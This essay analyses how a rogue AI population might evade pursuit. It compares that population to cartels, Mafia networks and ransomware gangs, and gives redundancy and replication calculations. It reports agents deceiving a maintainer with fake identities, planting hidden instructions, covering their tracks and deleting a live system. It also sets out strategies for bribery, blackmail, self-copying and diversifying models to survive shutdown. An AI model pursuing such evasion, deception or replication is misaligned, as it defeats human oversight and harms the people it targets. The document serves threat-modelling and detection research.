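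This is good evidence that AI can win arguments with strangers, but corrupting an official is a different task. A donor risks at most a pound, does nothing illegal and can forget the conversation the next day, whereas a corrupt official risks his job and his freedom and has to keep cooperating and keep quiet, perhaps for years. The AI did best by supplying information, but a police officer who refuses a cartel's money seldom does so for lack of information. Hackenburg and his colleagues say that the donations were low-stakes, and that an AI may not do so well against a persuader whom people already know and trust. For an official, that persuader may be a wife or colleague who tells him to refuse.

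An AI would not need to persuade any particular official if it could approach thousands, but each approach could be reported. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 percent of the employees it contacts accept, 5 percent report it, and the rest ignore it. The chance that somebody accepts before anybody reports is 1/(1 + 5), or about 17 percent. On average, five people would report it before the first one accepted. If somebody reports a cartel's envoy, the police may arrest him and make him talk, whereas an AI agent using a false identity would lose the account and could open another. A company that received repeated reports would still learn that someone was trying to bribe its staff, and could then check the accounts those employees handled.

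### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent used false identities to pressure a real person. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, had run a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of those runs and took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

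In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the change. The agent also sent people messages and files to get them to run its code, and a member of the public who suspected this opened the code in an isolated environment.

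The agent was trying to solve the exercise AISI had given it, and AISI could stop it, so it was not rogue. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without going outside its limits. AISI also does not know how far the agent realized the people were real, according to the technical report, as quoted by Willison. But nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse result.

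Humans have succeeded with a more patient version of this deception. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had added it after contributing useful work to the project for more than two years. During that time, other accounts complained that the overworked maintainer was too slow, and he eventually gave Jia Tan partial control. Nobody has publicly identified who was behind the name. Jia Tan earned the maintainer's trust without him knowing their face or family, so an agent might be able to do the same. But it would have to behave consistently for years, and the activity AISI described lasted only from 25 to 28 July.

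The Mythos 5 agent also tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might find and follow them. If companies leave more of their monitoring to AI, tricking the monitor could become more useful to a rogue agent than bribing an employee. An AI monitor has no debts or relatives for a rogue agent to exploit, but a trick that works on one copy may work on all of them.

### Promises and threats from an AI

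A corrupt official needs to believe that his partner will keep paying and will help him if something goes wrong. A cartel can hire him a lawyer, hide him from the police or support his family while he is in prison. It also has a reputation, because he can see what happened to others who took its money. An AI agent could pay in advance, in small instalments, so he would lose little if the payments stopped. But it could not hide him, and he would have no way of knowing whether other copies would honour its promises. An agent using an invented criminal identity could build a reputation over time, as sellers in online drug markets do, but only by first dealing honestly with many people.

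Threats would also be less frightening from an agent with no known history of hurting anyone. It could hire people to commit violence, and a market for this already exists. In 2025 Europol set up a task force against gangs that recruit teenagers online to carry out attacks for money. But the agent would have to find these people and trust them to act, when they might take the money and do nothing.

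A rogue AI could blackmail people without using gunmen. An employee who accepts its bribe gives it evidence against himself, and it can search large amounts of stolen correspondence for other secrets. It can also fabricate evidence against honest officials. The model in *¿Plata o Plomo?* predicts that where courts are weak, giving officials immunity from accusations of corruption will reduce corruption, because without immunity a group can threaten an honest official with a false charge. An AI could make such threats with very little effort. But a victim who doesn't fear for his life has less reason to give in, particularly if prosecutors promise leniency to anyone who comes forward early.

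### Accomplices who talk

Every human accomplice is a possible informant, so the risk of betrayal grows quickly as a group adds more of them. If each has a 5 percent chance of informing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will inform that year is 23 percent with five accomplices and 64 percent with twenty.

Cartels can tolerate the risk of betrayal partly because their accomplices are afraid and would incriminate themselves by talking. A corrupt official can serve them for many years before anyone informs on him. García Luna helped the Sinaloa cartel for about a decade, and American agents did not arrest him until December 2019, seven years after he left office.

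An AI's accomplices would probably talk sooner than a cartel's would. They would have no relatives in the organization and less reason to expect revenge, and some who had been willing to work for criminals might be horrified to learn they were working for a rogue AI. But most would have little to tell. A cartel informant can describe faces, houses and family connections, while someone who had only exchanged messages with an AI could give the police a false name, a payment address and an account of what he had done. That would help the police trace some of the AI's money and close some of its accounts, but it might not lead them to the rest of the AI population.

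A person who looked after the machines could do much more damage, because he would know where they were. If all the population's copies ran in one building, he could end it by reporting the location to the authorities. Spreading the copies across separate sites with different caretakers would limit the loss to one site if one caretaker informed the authorities.

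## Redundancy: replacing what is lost

A second site with its own caretaker helps a rogue AI population only if the population can replace a lost site before it loses the other. Outlawed groups likewise have to replace people. They constantly lose members to arrest, death, rivals and second thoughts, and a group that could not replace them would shrink to nothing however well it hid.

### Recruits and specialists

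Ordinary members are the easiest to replace, but a large group has to replace many of them. *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico* (Rafael Prieto-Curiel, Gian Maria Campedelli and Alejandro Hope, 2023) estimates that Mexico's cartels had between 160,000 and 185,000 members in 2022 and had to recruit 350 to 370 people a week to avoid collapse. That is nearly 19,000 people a year, or about 11 percent of the membership. The figures are rough because cartels don't publish membership data, so the paper infers recruitment from killings, disappearances and imprisonment.

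Specialists take longer to replace. A chemist or a money launderer has to be both competent and trustworthy, and a stranger who seems to be both may be an undercover police officer. *Disrupting Resilient Criminal Networks Through Data Analysis* (Cavallaro, De Meo and colleagues, 2020) reports that criminal groups therefore often find replacements among the relatives and friends of people already in the business. This helps the police, who can start looking for a successor in the same family.

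Some members can cover for others. *The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) used Dutch police intelligence from 2006 to 2023 and found that each criminal had between one and nine roles, such as trader, transporter or electrician. But most dealt mainly with people whose roles differed from their own, which suggests that few groups had a spare person for each role.

### Networks after arrests

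Police who have charted who knows whom in a criminal network can try to break it up by arresting the people who connect the others. Researchers can simulate this by deleting people from a chart of a real network. Cavallaro and her colleagues built two such charts from the court documents of Operation Montagna, an investigation of two Mafia families in Sicily that ended in 2007. One linked 101 people who had met under police surveillance, and the other linked 100 people whose phone calls the police had intercepted.

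The most effective method was to delete the people with the highest "betweenness", a measure of how often someone acts as a go-between. For a person *i*, it is

betweenness(*i*) = Σ σ(*s*,*t*|*i*) / σ(*s*,*t*)

where σ(*s*,*t*) counts the shortest chains of contacts between two other people, *s* and *t*, and σ(*s*,*t*|*i*) counts those that pass through *i*. The sum covers every such pair. Someone who is the only link between two families scores highly even if he knows few people. Deleting the top 5 percent, or about five people, cut the network's connectivity by 70 percent. Ficara, Curreri and colleagues (2022), in *Human and social capital strategies for Mafia network disruption*, used the same investigation to compare this approach with removing people by role. Removing the best-connected people destroyed the network in the fewest steps, though removing the *caporegimes*, who run crews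 of soldiers, also looked promising.

These results are too favourable to the police, because nobody in the simulations makes a new contact after the arrests. Cavallaro and her colleagues acknowledge this. The police also rarely have a complete chart of the network. Darmadi, Nguyen and Wilson (2026), in *Efficient Disruption of Criminal Networks through Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithms*, point out that the Montagna data leave out anyone the investigators never identified.

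In *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (2014), Paul Duijn, Victor Kashirin and Peter Sloot simulated how a criminal network recovers after losing members. They used Dutch police intelligence on people involved in growing cannabis, and sorted them by their jobs in the business, from supplying equipment to selling the crop. They tested removing well-connected people, go-betweens, holders of particular jobs, and people chosen at random. After each removal, the remaining members looked for someone else in the network to do the missing person's job.

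The removals did little lasting damage, and the network sometimes became more efficient. When a go-between disappears, the people he connected have to find new partners, and their new contacts can create shortcuts through the network. Duijn and his colleagues concluded that police do best to intervene early, before a network has had time to reorganize, and then to keep intervening, because the new contacts also leave its members more exposed.

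Their simulation had no newcomers, as *Growth and Containment of a Hierarchical Criminal Network* (Marshak, Rombach and colleagues, 2018) points out. In this paper's model, a kingpin recruits members who recruit others, while investigators start with a street dealer and follow one contact after another. They may reach the kingpin or end up with another street dealer who knows nothing useful. Finding the kingpin becomes more expensive as the organization grows, so early action works best in this model too. But the model assumes that the organization dies when the police catch its leader, and real organizations often survive.

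Van Elteren and his colleagues built a model in which people choose whether to commit crimes and whom to work with. Working with someone in a different role brings benefits, but contacts also bring risk. The researchers adjusted the model until its networks resembled the Dutch one, then simulated arrests of up to 20 people at a time. Many networks returned to their earlier level of crime, particularly after random arrests. Arresting go-betweens worked best, though the effect faded. In some runs the network broke into smaller groups that had fewer contacts and committed more crime, an effect the researchers call "criminal opacity amplification".

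Duijn's group and van Elteren's therefore disagree about whether arrests make a network easier to see, probably because they start from different assumptions. Duijn's group assumes that criminals always look for a replacement and so keep adding contacts, while van Elteren's lets them drop contacts that have become too risky. The best evidence would be a real network that the police kept watching after an arrest, and Giulia Berlusconi found one in Italian court records. Police arrested a key member of a drug trafficking network mid-investigation and listened to the others for another year. The members put security ahead of efficiency, as in van Elteren's model, and continued to work together. This is only one network, though, and the police could still hear its members.

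As larger-scale evidence, van Elteren and his colleagues cite Operation Venetic in 2020, in which police from Britain, France and the Netherlands made more than 800 arrests. Within months the Dutch authorities were seizing huge amounts of drugs in Rotterdam, and British drug markets soon reached record levels. Seizures can also rise because police search harder, so the Rotterdam seizures are weaker evidence than the British markets. The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) reports that the researchers want police to replace single large operations with continuous ones that track changes in a network.

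### Removing the leader

Decapitation means killing or arresting an organization's leaders in order to break it. Its best-known success was against the Medellín cartel, which collapsed after Colombian police killed its leader, Pablo Escobar, in December 1993. Marshak and his colleagues report that the US Drug Enforcement Administration gives much of the credit to its own "kingpin strategy" of pursuing the senior members who ran the cartel's operations.

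In 1992 Escobar ordered the killing of two of his main partners, and some of their associates joined his rivals from Cali in a vigilante group, Los Pepes, which murdered his lawyers, accountants and gunmen. By the time the police found him, he had few people left who could have succeeded him. The cocaine trade continued. The Cali cartel took over much of it, and smaller groups replaced Cali after the police arrested its leaders in 1995.

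Estimating how often decapitation works requires comparing many cases. *Targeting Top Terrorists* (Price, 2012) studied 207 terrorist groups and found that losing a leader in its first year made a group more than eight times as likely to end. The effect halved by the tenth year and may have disappeared after about twenty. *Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston, 2012) compared successful attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders with failed ones, and found that governments did better after the successes. This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, because luck often decides whether a raid succeeds. Neither finding necessarily applies to cartels, because a dead trafficker's successor inherits a business that still makes money.

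Mexican cartels have usually split after losing a leader. Small Wars Journal cites the Zetas and the Beltrán Leyva Organization, which fragmented after its leader's death in 2009. The Jalisco New Generation Cartel also came out of a split. After the Milenio cartel lost its leader and an important ally around 2010, it divided into two factions that fought for control of the drug trade in Jalisco, according to La Gaceta's *Quién era “El Mencho”, el jefe del Cartel de Jalisco* (2026). One faction, led by Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as El Mencho, became the Jalisco cartel and grew far larger and stronger than Milenio had been.

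Mexican federal forces killed Oseguera in Tapalpa, Jalisco, on 22 February 2026. His gunmen retaliated by burning shops and banks and blocking roads in Guadalajara and well beyond it. The defence intelligence company Janes thought his death would very likely make the cartel more prone to fragment during 2026, because he had no clear successor. In DT Next's *Mexico killed 'El Mencho.' What's next for the drug cartel he led?* (2026), the security consultant David Saucedo warned of a war of succession if the cartel's four main commanders could not agree.

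No such war had broken out by October. *¿Qué pasó con el CJNG tras la muerte de 'El Mencho'?* (Alcántara Contreras, 2026) reports that an assessment by the Overseas Security Advisory Council, which the US State Department coordinates, found that the cartel had avoided a major internal conflict. The assessment attributed this partly to regional structures that could carry on without waiting for one man's decisions. According to the Latin Times, the research group InSight Crime predicted soon after the killing that cocaine shipments would see little disruption because the cartel relied on allies in Colombia, Ecuador and Guatemala.

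The cartel also had an heir. Mexico had extradited Oseguera's son to the United States in 2020, and several of Oseguera's brothers were under arrest, so the leadership passed to his stepson, Juan Carlos Valencia González. RUSI's *The Limits of Decapitation* (2026) notes that Valencia González already commanded the cartel's elite unit and that his own father had founded Milenio. In August, *A seis meses de la muerte de “El Mencho”* (Sanchez, 2026) described his power as absolute. The United States raised its reward for his capture from $5 million to $25 million, according to Mexico News Daily's *Reward for CJNG’s new leader jumps to $25 million* (2026).

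Others doubt that he controls so much. Mexico's security secretary, Omar García Harfuch, said in June that the cartel was dividing into regional factions, but that violence had not risen overall because each commander had his own territory. Both accounts could be true if the regional bosses recognize Valencia González as leader but mostly run their own affairs. The American assessment also found no large new offensives or important gains in territory since February, which may mean the cartel is weaker.

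Eight months is also too short to rule out a split. The Zetas lost their leader, Heriberto Lazcano, in October 2012, and his successor led the group until marines captured him nine months later. The way the state pursues the cartel may also help explain why it has held together so far. CTC Sentinel (2026) argues that accounts of Mexican crime often overlook how much security policy shapes what criminal groups do.

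### Secrecy against efficiency

Regional commanders who can act alone protect a cartel if it loses its leader, but they make it harder for the leader to move men and money where he wants them. Manzi (2026) describes a similar trade-off for drug trafficking organizations in general. Members in close contact can respond faster and do more business than members who work in separate compartments, but investigators can detect them more easily.

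Suppose a group has 50 members who all know one another. It has 1,225 links (50 × 49 / 2), any message can arrive in one step, and any member who talks to the police can name the other 49. Suppose the group then divides into ten cells of five, arranged in a chain, with one link between each cell and the next. Only 109 links remain, and most members can name just four people. But a message from one end of the chain to the other may take 19 steps if each cell uses different members to receive and pass on messages. If the police arrest someone in the middle who carries messages between cells, the two halves lose contact.

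The Provisional IRA made this trade in the late 1970s, when it moved from large units modelled on an army's to small cells, so that an informer could do less damage. It kept fighting until the 1990s but carried out far fewer attacks than in the early 1970s, a decline that also had other causes. The bosses in the Montagna investigation seem to have made a similar trade. Ficara and her colleagues list four bosses in the network of meetings and none in the network of phone calls. Avoiding the telephone made the bosses slower to reach, and police surveillance still recorded their meetings.

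RAND found that unified hierarchies do better at insurgency than fragmented networks, which seems to count against cells. A central command can concentrate its forces, settle disputes and negotiate. It can also forbid attacks that would turn people against the movement. RAND found that insurgents who used terror broadly tended to lose, while those who avoided killing innocent civilians did better.

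The finding is weaker evidence about persistence, because it measures success by winning. A group that only needs to survive has less use for concentrated force. Most insurgencies also combine hierarchical and networked structures, and urban ones tend to be more networked than rural ones. Urban insurgencies usually lack havens too, so it is hard to tell how much of their poor record comes from their structure. Some movements may also be fragmented because they are losing.

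Resisting damage and recovering from it can also call for different structures. *Explainable multi-agent learning for adaptive terrorist network disruption* (2026) cites studies in which targeting key members broke Mafia-type networks more easily than decentralized terrorist networks, but the Mafia-type networks often recovered faster.

### Copies instead of recruits

A rogue AI population would have no shortage of trustworthy recruits. It could replace a lost agent with a new one started from the same weights, which would have the same skills without training, so no agent would be its only chemist or negotiator. Removing its leader would also be less effective. The Jalisco cartel had to hope that its commanders would accept Valencia González, whereas any agent with a copy of the lost leader's records could take over with the same judgement.

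The population would struggle to replace everything its agents use. A new agent needs a machine, and often an account, some money and a way to reach the others. Even the weights take time to move. If a compressed frontier model is 5 terabytes, as Greenblatt guesses, transferring it would take about eleven hours on a connection of one gigabit a second, and more than four days on one a tenth as fast. This assumes that the agents can make the copies without human help, as some models have done in experiments.

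A new agent would also need the old agent's records to find the old agent's accounts and the other agents. If every cell keeps a full set of records, any cell can rebuild the population, but pursuers who capture one cell can find all the others. A cartel takes the same risk when its accountant keeps a complete ledger.

However, secrecy may hamper coordination less among AI copies than among people. Fifty gunmen in separate cells need to exchange messages to agree on a plan, but fifty copies of one model might reach similar plans without any messages, because they would reason about the same situation in much the same way. If they lost contact, each might even guess where the others would try to meet.

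The police could make the same guess if they had the weights, which they could download or get from the model's developer. They could put their own copy in the fugitives' position thousands of times, with small variations, and record where it tries to hide, whom it contacts and how it writes. The police hunting Escobar could not rerun his decisions to predict where he would sleep next. These simulations would be less accurate against agents whose memories or instructions the police did not know, but would still help the police decide which hiding places to search first.

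### One flaw in fifty cells

Suppose a population has 50 cells, and pursuers have a 0.9 chance of finding and closing each one within a year. If each cell's fate is independent of the others, the chance of losing all 50 is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5 percent

If pursuers find nine out of ten cells, a network of fifty would still have five left on average. This is the advantage of Wijk's dozens or hundreds of cells.

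The result depends on independence. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one weakness brings down many supposedly separate units together. Let *q* be the chance that pursuers discover a flaw that exposes every cell, *p* the chance that they find any given cell without it, and *n* the number of cells. Then

chance of losing every cell = *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ⁿ

The table uses *p* = 0.9, first with no shared flaw and then with *q* = 0.3.

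| Number of cells | All lost, no shared flaw | All lost, 30% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 54% |
| 20 | 12% | 39% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 30.4% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 30.0% |

Going from 50 cells to 100 changes the middle column enormously and the last column hardly at all. With a shared flaw, no number of cells brings the risk below 30 percent. Reducing *q* from 0.3 to 0.1 would help a population of 50 far more than adding cells, lowering its risk to about 10 percent. The flaw might be a trick that makes any copy reveal its location, a bug in the software that runs the model, or a payment service that every cell uses.

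Human criminals have common-cause failures too. Operation Venetic was possible because police had broken into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service with about 60,000 users. Gangs that had never heard of one another were exposed together because they had bought the same phones. Europol counted more than 6,500 arrests worldwide by 2023. But the phones were the gangs' main shared weakness, and many traffickers had never used one. Copies of a single AI model would have more in common than the gangs did, because they would share ways of reasoning as well as equipment.

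The 0.5 percent figure also covers only one year. If the population starts with 50 independent cells and replaces none, each has a 0.99 chance of falling within two years, and the chance of losing them all rises to 0.99⁵⁰, or 61 percent. After three years it is 95 percent. Spare cells delay the population's collapse, but it must build new ones to survive for long.

### Growing faster than the losses

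If a population loses a share *L* of its copies each month, and each survivor then adds *g* new ones, it grows only if

(1 − *L*)(1 + *g*) > 1, which means *g* > *L* / (1 − *L*)

With *L* at 40 percent, 60 of every 100 copies survive and must make 40 more to keep the population level, so each must add about 0.67 copies a month. The required rate rises steeply with losses, from 0.11 copies per survivor at 10 percent a month to four at 80 percent. The Mexican cartels, by comparison, replace about 1 percent of their members a month.

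Small differences in the replacement rate compound quickly. A population that starts with 100 copies and loses 40 percent each month will have about 28 after a year if each survivor adds an average of 0.5 copies a month, and about 250 if each adds 0.8.

Copying speed is unlikely to be the limit, since an agent with a suitable machine could add far more than 0.67 copies in a month. But each copy needs its own share of computing power, so a population whose income pays for five copies can't keep a sixth running on rented machines. When pursuers shut down a machine, the population may also lose rent it has paid in advance.

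Losses are also likely to rise as the population grows, because more agents make more payments, send more messages and make more mistakes. Ngo gave this reason for thinking that extra labour would make rogue agents easier to detect. Growth would then slow until new agents only replaced those lost. A cautious population might choose to stay small, but it would have fewer spare agents if its pursuers got lucky.

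Fast growth also does not protect against a shared flaw. If a population grows from 100 copies to 250, all 250 have the same weakness. If pursuers have a 30 percent chance of finding it each year, they have an 83 percent chance of finding it within five years.

### Copies that differ and still cooperate

A rogue population could reduce this risk by making its cells different. It would be easiest to vary things outside the model, such as hosts, software and payment methods, so that no single company or bug would expose every cell. Different instructions and memories would also lead cells to make somewhat different decisions. Changing the weights through further training would make the cells differ more, but it takes computing power and may damage skills the agents need.

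Running cells on entirely different models should help most. Suppose the 50 cells are split into five families of ten, each family uses a different model, and each model has a separate 30 percent chance of a fatal flaw. The chance of losing any one family is 54 percent, as in the table's first row. The chance of losing all five is 0.54⁵, or about 5 percent, compared with 30 percent if all 50 cells share one model.

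The five flaws may not be separate, however. Companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues showed that text designed to make small open models ignore their safety training also worked on several commercial ones. Developers have since replaced those models, and a wrong answer on a test differs from a mistake that reveals a hiding place. But both results suggest that five families would provide less protection than the calculation implies.

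Agents built on different models might also be worse at working together. Those built on the same model have some reason to expect similar goals and behaviour from one another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 joined forces although nobody had told them to, but they had a common purpose because they were all working on the same evaluation. Even so, about 500 other agents on their message board did not take part. Agents on different models, scattered across the world with their own funds, might have much less in common.

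Their interests could also diverge over time. A cell that has to find its own money and machines may come to treat other cells as competitors, much as Milenio's two factions fought over Jalisco. It might even report a rival to the authorities. Escobar's former associates, who had known him for years, helped to destroy him.

Cells would also have to recognize one another, which is harder for copies of a model than for people. A trafficker knows his cousin's face and voice, but an agent that trusts anything that reasons and writes as it does would also trust an investigator's copy of the same model. Cells could identify themselves with secret cryptographic keys, but pursuers who captured a cell might obtain its keys and use them to pose as the cell.

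Pursuers might not need a convincing impostor. In *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, Duxbury and Haynie (2020) simulated attacks on an online drug market, using data on 16,847 exchanges between 7,295 users. Removing the most important users worked if the attack was large enough. When the attackers could reach only a small part of the market, they deterred more trade by removing many weakly connected users or by flooding the market with misleading signals. The buyers and sellers could stop trading and go elsewhere. Rogue cells that stopped trusting their messages could keep running separately, but they could no longer warn one another or rebuild lost cells.

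## How pursuit succeeds, and how hard states try

Distrust breaks up human groups too, and police, spies and private researchers work hard to create it. Pursuit can also succeed when members defect, when police seize equipment a group depends on or ruin the group's reputation, or when a government negotiates an end to the fighting.

### Infiltrators, informers and defectors

Jon DiMaggio, an American security researcher, tried to join LockBit by posing as a vain young man who wanted to become a cybercriminal. Iglesias Fraga (2026), in *Dos años infiltrado en el mayor grupo de ransomware*, describes how the gang interviewed him and turned him down but left him in its chat channel. He noticed that at least two people were writing from the same account, and he learned to recognize the one in charge. The gang took six months to find him out. In early 2023, after publishing his first report on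 LockBit, he wrote to the gang under his real name, and his contact kept talking to him about enemies and colleagues. The affiliates worked in teams of two to five and often quarrelled over late payments or percentages. DiMaggio sometimes provoked these quarrels by telling one affiliate that another was posting things about him.

Armies and police forces have placed agents much deeper inside armed movements. The British army had an agent code-named Stakeknife in the IRA unit that interrogated suspected informers. He was involved in murders, and a police inquiry concluded in 2024 that his work had probably led to more deaths than it prevented.

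Defectors badly damaged the Red Brigades, a left-wing group that kidnapped and killed officials in Italy. Police arrested Patrizio Peci, a leading member in Turin, in February 1980, and what he told them led to dozens of arrests. Italy then passed laws that cut the sentences of members who cooperated, which gave each prisoner a reason to talk before somebody else did. The Red Brigades murdered Peci's brother in 1981, but other members still came forward. Rewards can have a similar effect on members who are still free. In March 2008 a bodyguard killed Iván Ríos, one of the FARC's top commanders, and took his severed hand to the Colombian army as proof.

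### Operation Cronos

LockBit was the largest ransomware service in the world when the police moved against it. Trend Micro, a security company, estimated that LockBit accounted for between a quarter and a third of all ransomware attacks in 2023. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) attributes more than 2,500 victims and $500 million in ransoms to LockBit from 2020 to 2024.

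In February 2024 the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency, Europol and ten other partners seized the group's leak site, its source code and the control panels that affiliates used to run their attacks. They also took down 34 servers in eight countries, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and obtained keys that victims could use to recover their files. Police in Poland and Ukraine arrested two people.

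The police took over the leak site and published their own material about the gang there, keeping the site's design and the countdown clocks that LockBit had used to frighten victims. They listed nearly 200 affiliates by username. Affiliates who logged in to the control panel saw a message that the police had their details. SC Media reports that the police also revealed how LockBit had broken its promises to provide anonymity and to delete victims' data. Affiliates take most of the risk in an attack and have to trust the service with their money and identities, so these revelations gave them good reasons to leave.

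In May 2024 the authorities named Dmitry Khoroshev as the man they believed to be LockBit's administrator, and the United States charged and sanctioned him. They also published details of his passports and email addresses, according to a timeline by the security company Vali Cyber. The administrator, who had once offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him, denied being Khoroshev.

LockBit opened a new leak site within five days of the seizure and announced that it was operating again, but Trend Micro found that its activity contradicted this claim. The National Crime Agency said in May that the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69. A year later an unknown person broke into one of LockBit's control panels and leaked its database. According to the security company Arete, the database contained 4,442 messages from ransom negotiations and listed 75 people with access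 to the panel, along with their unencrypted passwords.

Many affiliates went to other services. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2025* reports that RansomHub became the dominant one until it abruptly shut down in April 2025, and that Qilin then became more prominent. Some members may have started again under a new name. Infosecurity Magazine's *SafePay Has Compromised 600 Critical Infrastructure Victims Worldwide* reports that SafePay, one of the most active groups of 2026, is believed to be a rebrand of LockBit and other well-known groups.

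LockBit's own comeback has been modest. It claimed 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, which put it fourth among ransomware groups, but that was only about 8 percent of the total Check Point Research counted, and some may have been recycled or invented. Only 21 percent were American, compared with more than half before the operation, perhaps because affiliates wanted to avoid American investigators. Claims then fell to 14 in July and 18 in August, when Qilin claimed 150, according to CYFIRMA's *Tracking Ransomware*. Montini's *LockBit 5.0 Ransomware* reports 15 for the 30 days to 16 November. Some attacks under the name may not be LockBit's, because somebody leaked the tools for building an older version of its ransomware in 2022. That version accounted for half of the dozen or so attacks that researchers linked to LockBit in September 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New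 LockBit Ransomware Victims Identified by Security Researchers*.

Operation Cronos therefore badly damaged the organization but left most of its members free. A researcher quoted in ITPro's *5 RaaS groups that should be on businesses' radars* thinks LockBit's return shows how hard it is to suppress ransomware while the people behind it are at large. Police do catch some ransomware criminals years later. LB.ua's *В Україні викрили міжнародне хакерське угруповання яке отримало понад 40 млн доларів* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Ukrainian prosecutors and the FBI announced a case against an organization of at least 27 people that had taken more than $40.5 million from 28 companies. The organization belonged to a wider network that included former members of Conti, which had closed more than four years earlier. Four key suspects were in custody.

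Trust within ransomware groups also breaks down without police involvement. ITPro's *No honor amongst thieves, as hacker betrays his own gang* describes a hacker known as Azazel, an affiliate of The Gentlemen, who used the gang's tools to attack more than two dozen organizations. He published stolen data on his own leak site and kept the gang's share of the proceeds.

### Peace agreements

The FARC could negotiate because most of its fronts obeyed its commanders and because Colombia could give it something it wanted. The 2016 agreement guaranteed the movement's new political party ten seats in Congress for two terms and offered reduced penalties to members who admitted their crimes. About 7,000 fighters handed their weapons to United Nations observers. But some fronts refused to take part, and in 2019 the FARC's chief negotiator, Iván Márquez, accused the government of betraying the agreement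 and announced that he was taking up arms again.

In Northern Ireland the two sides took even longer to trust each other. The IRA's political allies accepted the peace agreement in 1998, but an independent commission confirmed only in 2005 that the IRA had put its weapons out of use. Two clergymen witnessed the last of the disarmament so that people who distrusted the IRA would have someone they could believe.

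### Using these methods against an AI

Seizing equipment should harm a rogue AI population more than it harmed LockBit. LockBit's members were at home when the police took its servers, whereas an AI agent stops when the police seize the machine it runs on. But LockBit recovered from backups in five days, and an AI population with spare machines might recover faster.

A rogue AI population might be easier to infiltrate in some ways. Even if a captured copy did not cooperate, pursuers could use its memories and instructions to simulate the other copies more accurately than they could with the weights alone. Suppose the captured copy chose the same kind of hosting company in 400 of 1,000 simulated runs. The margin of error on that 40 percent would be only about 3 percentage points, so pursuers could estimate fairly precisely how often a similar copy would make the same choice.

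But the simulation has to be convincing. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told evaluators it suspected it was being tested. A captured agent with the same suspicion could behave differently, whether deliberately or not. Investigators could also learn little from its general habits about accounts and machines that other cells had set up since it last heard from them.

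Encouraging defection may not work at all against AI copies. A copy has no prison sentence to shorten and no family to protect, and if every copy wants the same thing, perhaps none would want to betray the rest. But an AI might value its own continued operation, or something else the authorities could offer. The authorities could test different offers on a captured copy before making one to the cells still at large. If the copies reason alike, an offer that persuaded one might persuade many, whereas the Italian police had to win over the Red Brigades' members one by one.

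Police hurt LockBit most by destroying its affiliates' trust, but this method would be less effective against a rogue AI population. Affiliates needed LockBit's administrator to pay them and keep their names secret, but AI copies with shared goals could cooperate without either promise. The AIs would still need the trust of outsiders, such as hosting companies or extortion victims. Police could publicize any promises the AIs broke to these outsiders, as they did with LockBit.

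A settlement would be harder still. The government would first have to know what the AIs wanted and whether they were telling the truth about it. It would then need an agreement that bound every cell, including cells that had lost contact. Copies that reason alike might all accept the same terms, which would make agreement easier than it was among the FARC's quarrelling commanders. But compliance would be harder to verify, because observers can count rifles but can't prove that the last copy of a file is gone. The AIs would also have reason to distrust the government, which could break its promises and switch them off once they had revealed where they were running.

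### Detecting uncontrolled AI from public traces

Pursuers have to know that a rogue population exists before they can use any of these methods. Intelligence agencies and AI companies see most of the relevant data, but Bollinger and colleagues ask how much outsiders could learn from public sources. They draw on a literature review and 14 specialist interviews to list twelve traces that an uncontrolled AI might leave, and rate how feasible each is to monitor and how much it would reveal. The table gives six.

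| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Published conversations in which an AI manipulates or defies its users | High | High |
| Work far beyond what the task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial goal | High | High |
| Explanations that sound plausible but hide what the AI is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections or copies on other servers | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |
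| Budgets and purchases that show an AI's role in an institution growing | High | Medium |
| Activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low |

Some of this monitoring already happens. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, collects conversations that users have shared online and has documented hundreds of incidents. These are warning signs in systems that people still control. In December 2025, according to Bollinger and colleagues, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services went far beyond a routine bug fix by deleting and rebuilding a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

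Speed is a poor clue because an AI can easily slow down and many legitimate programs work around the clock. Bollinger and colleagues accept that loss of control cannot be detected from public sources in real time or with high confidence. Nobody has tested their methods on a confirmed case, because the team knows of none.

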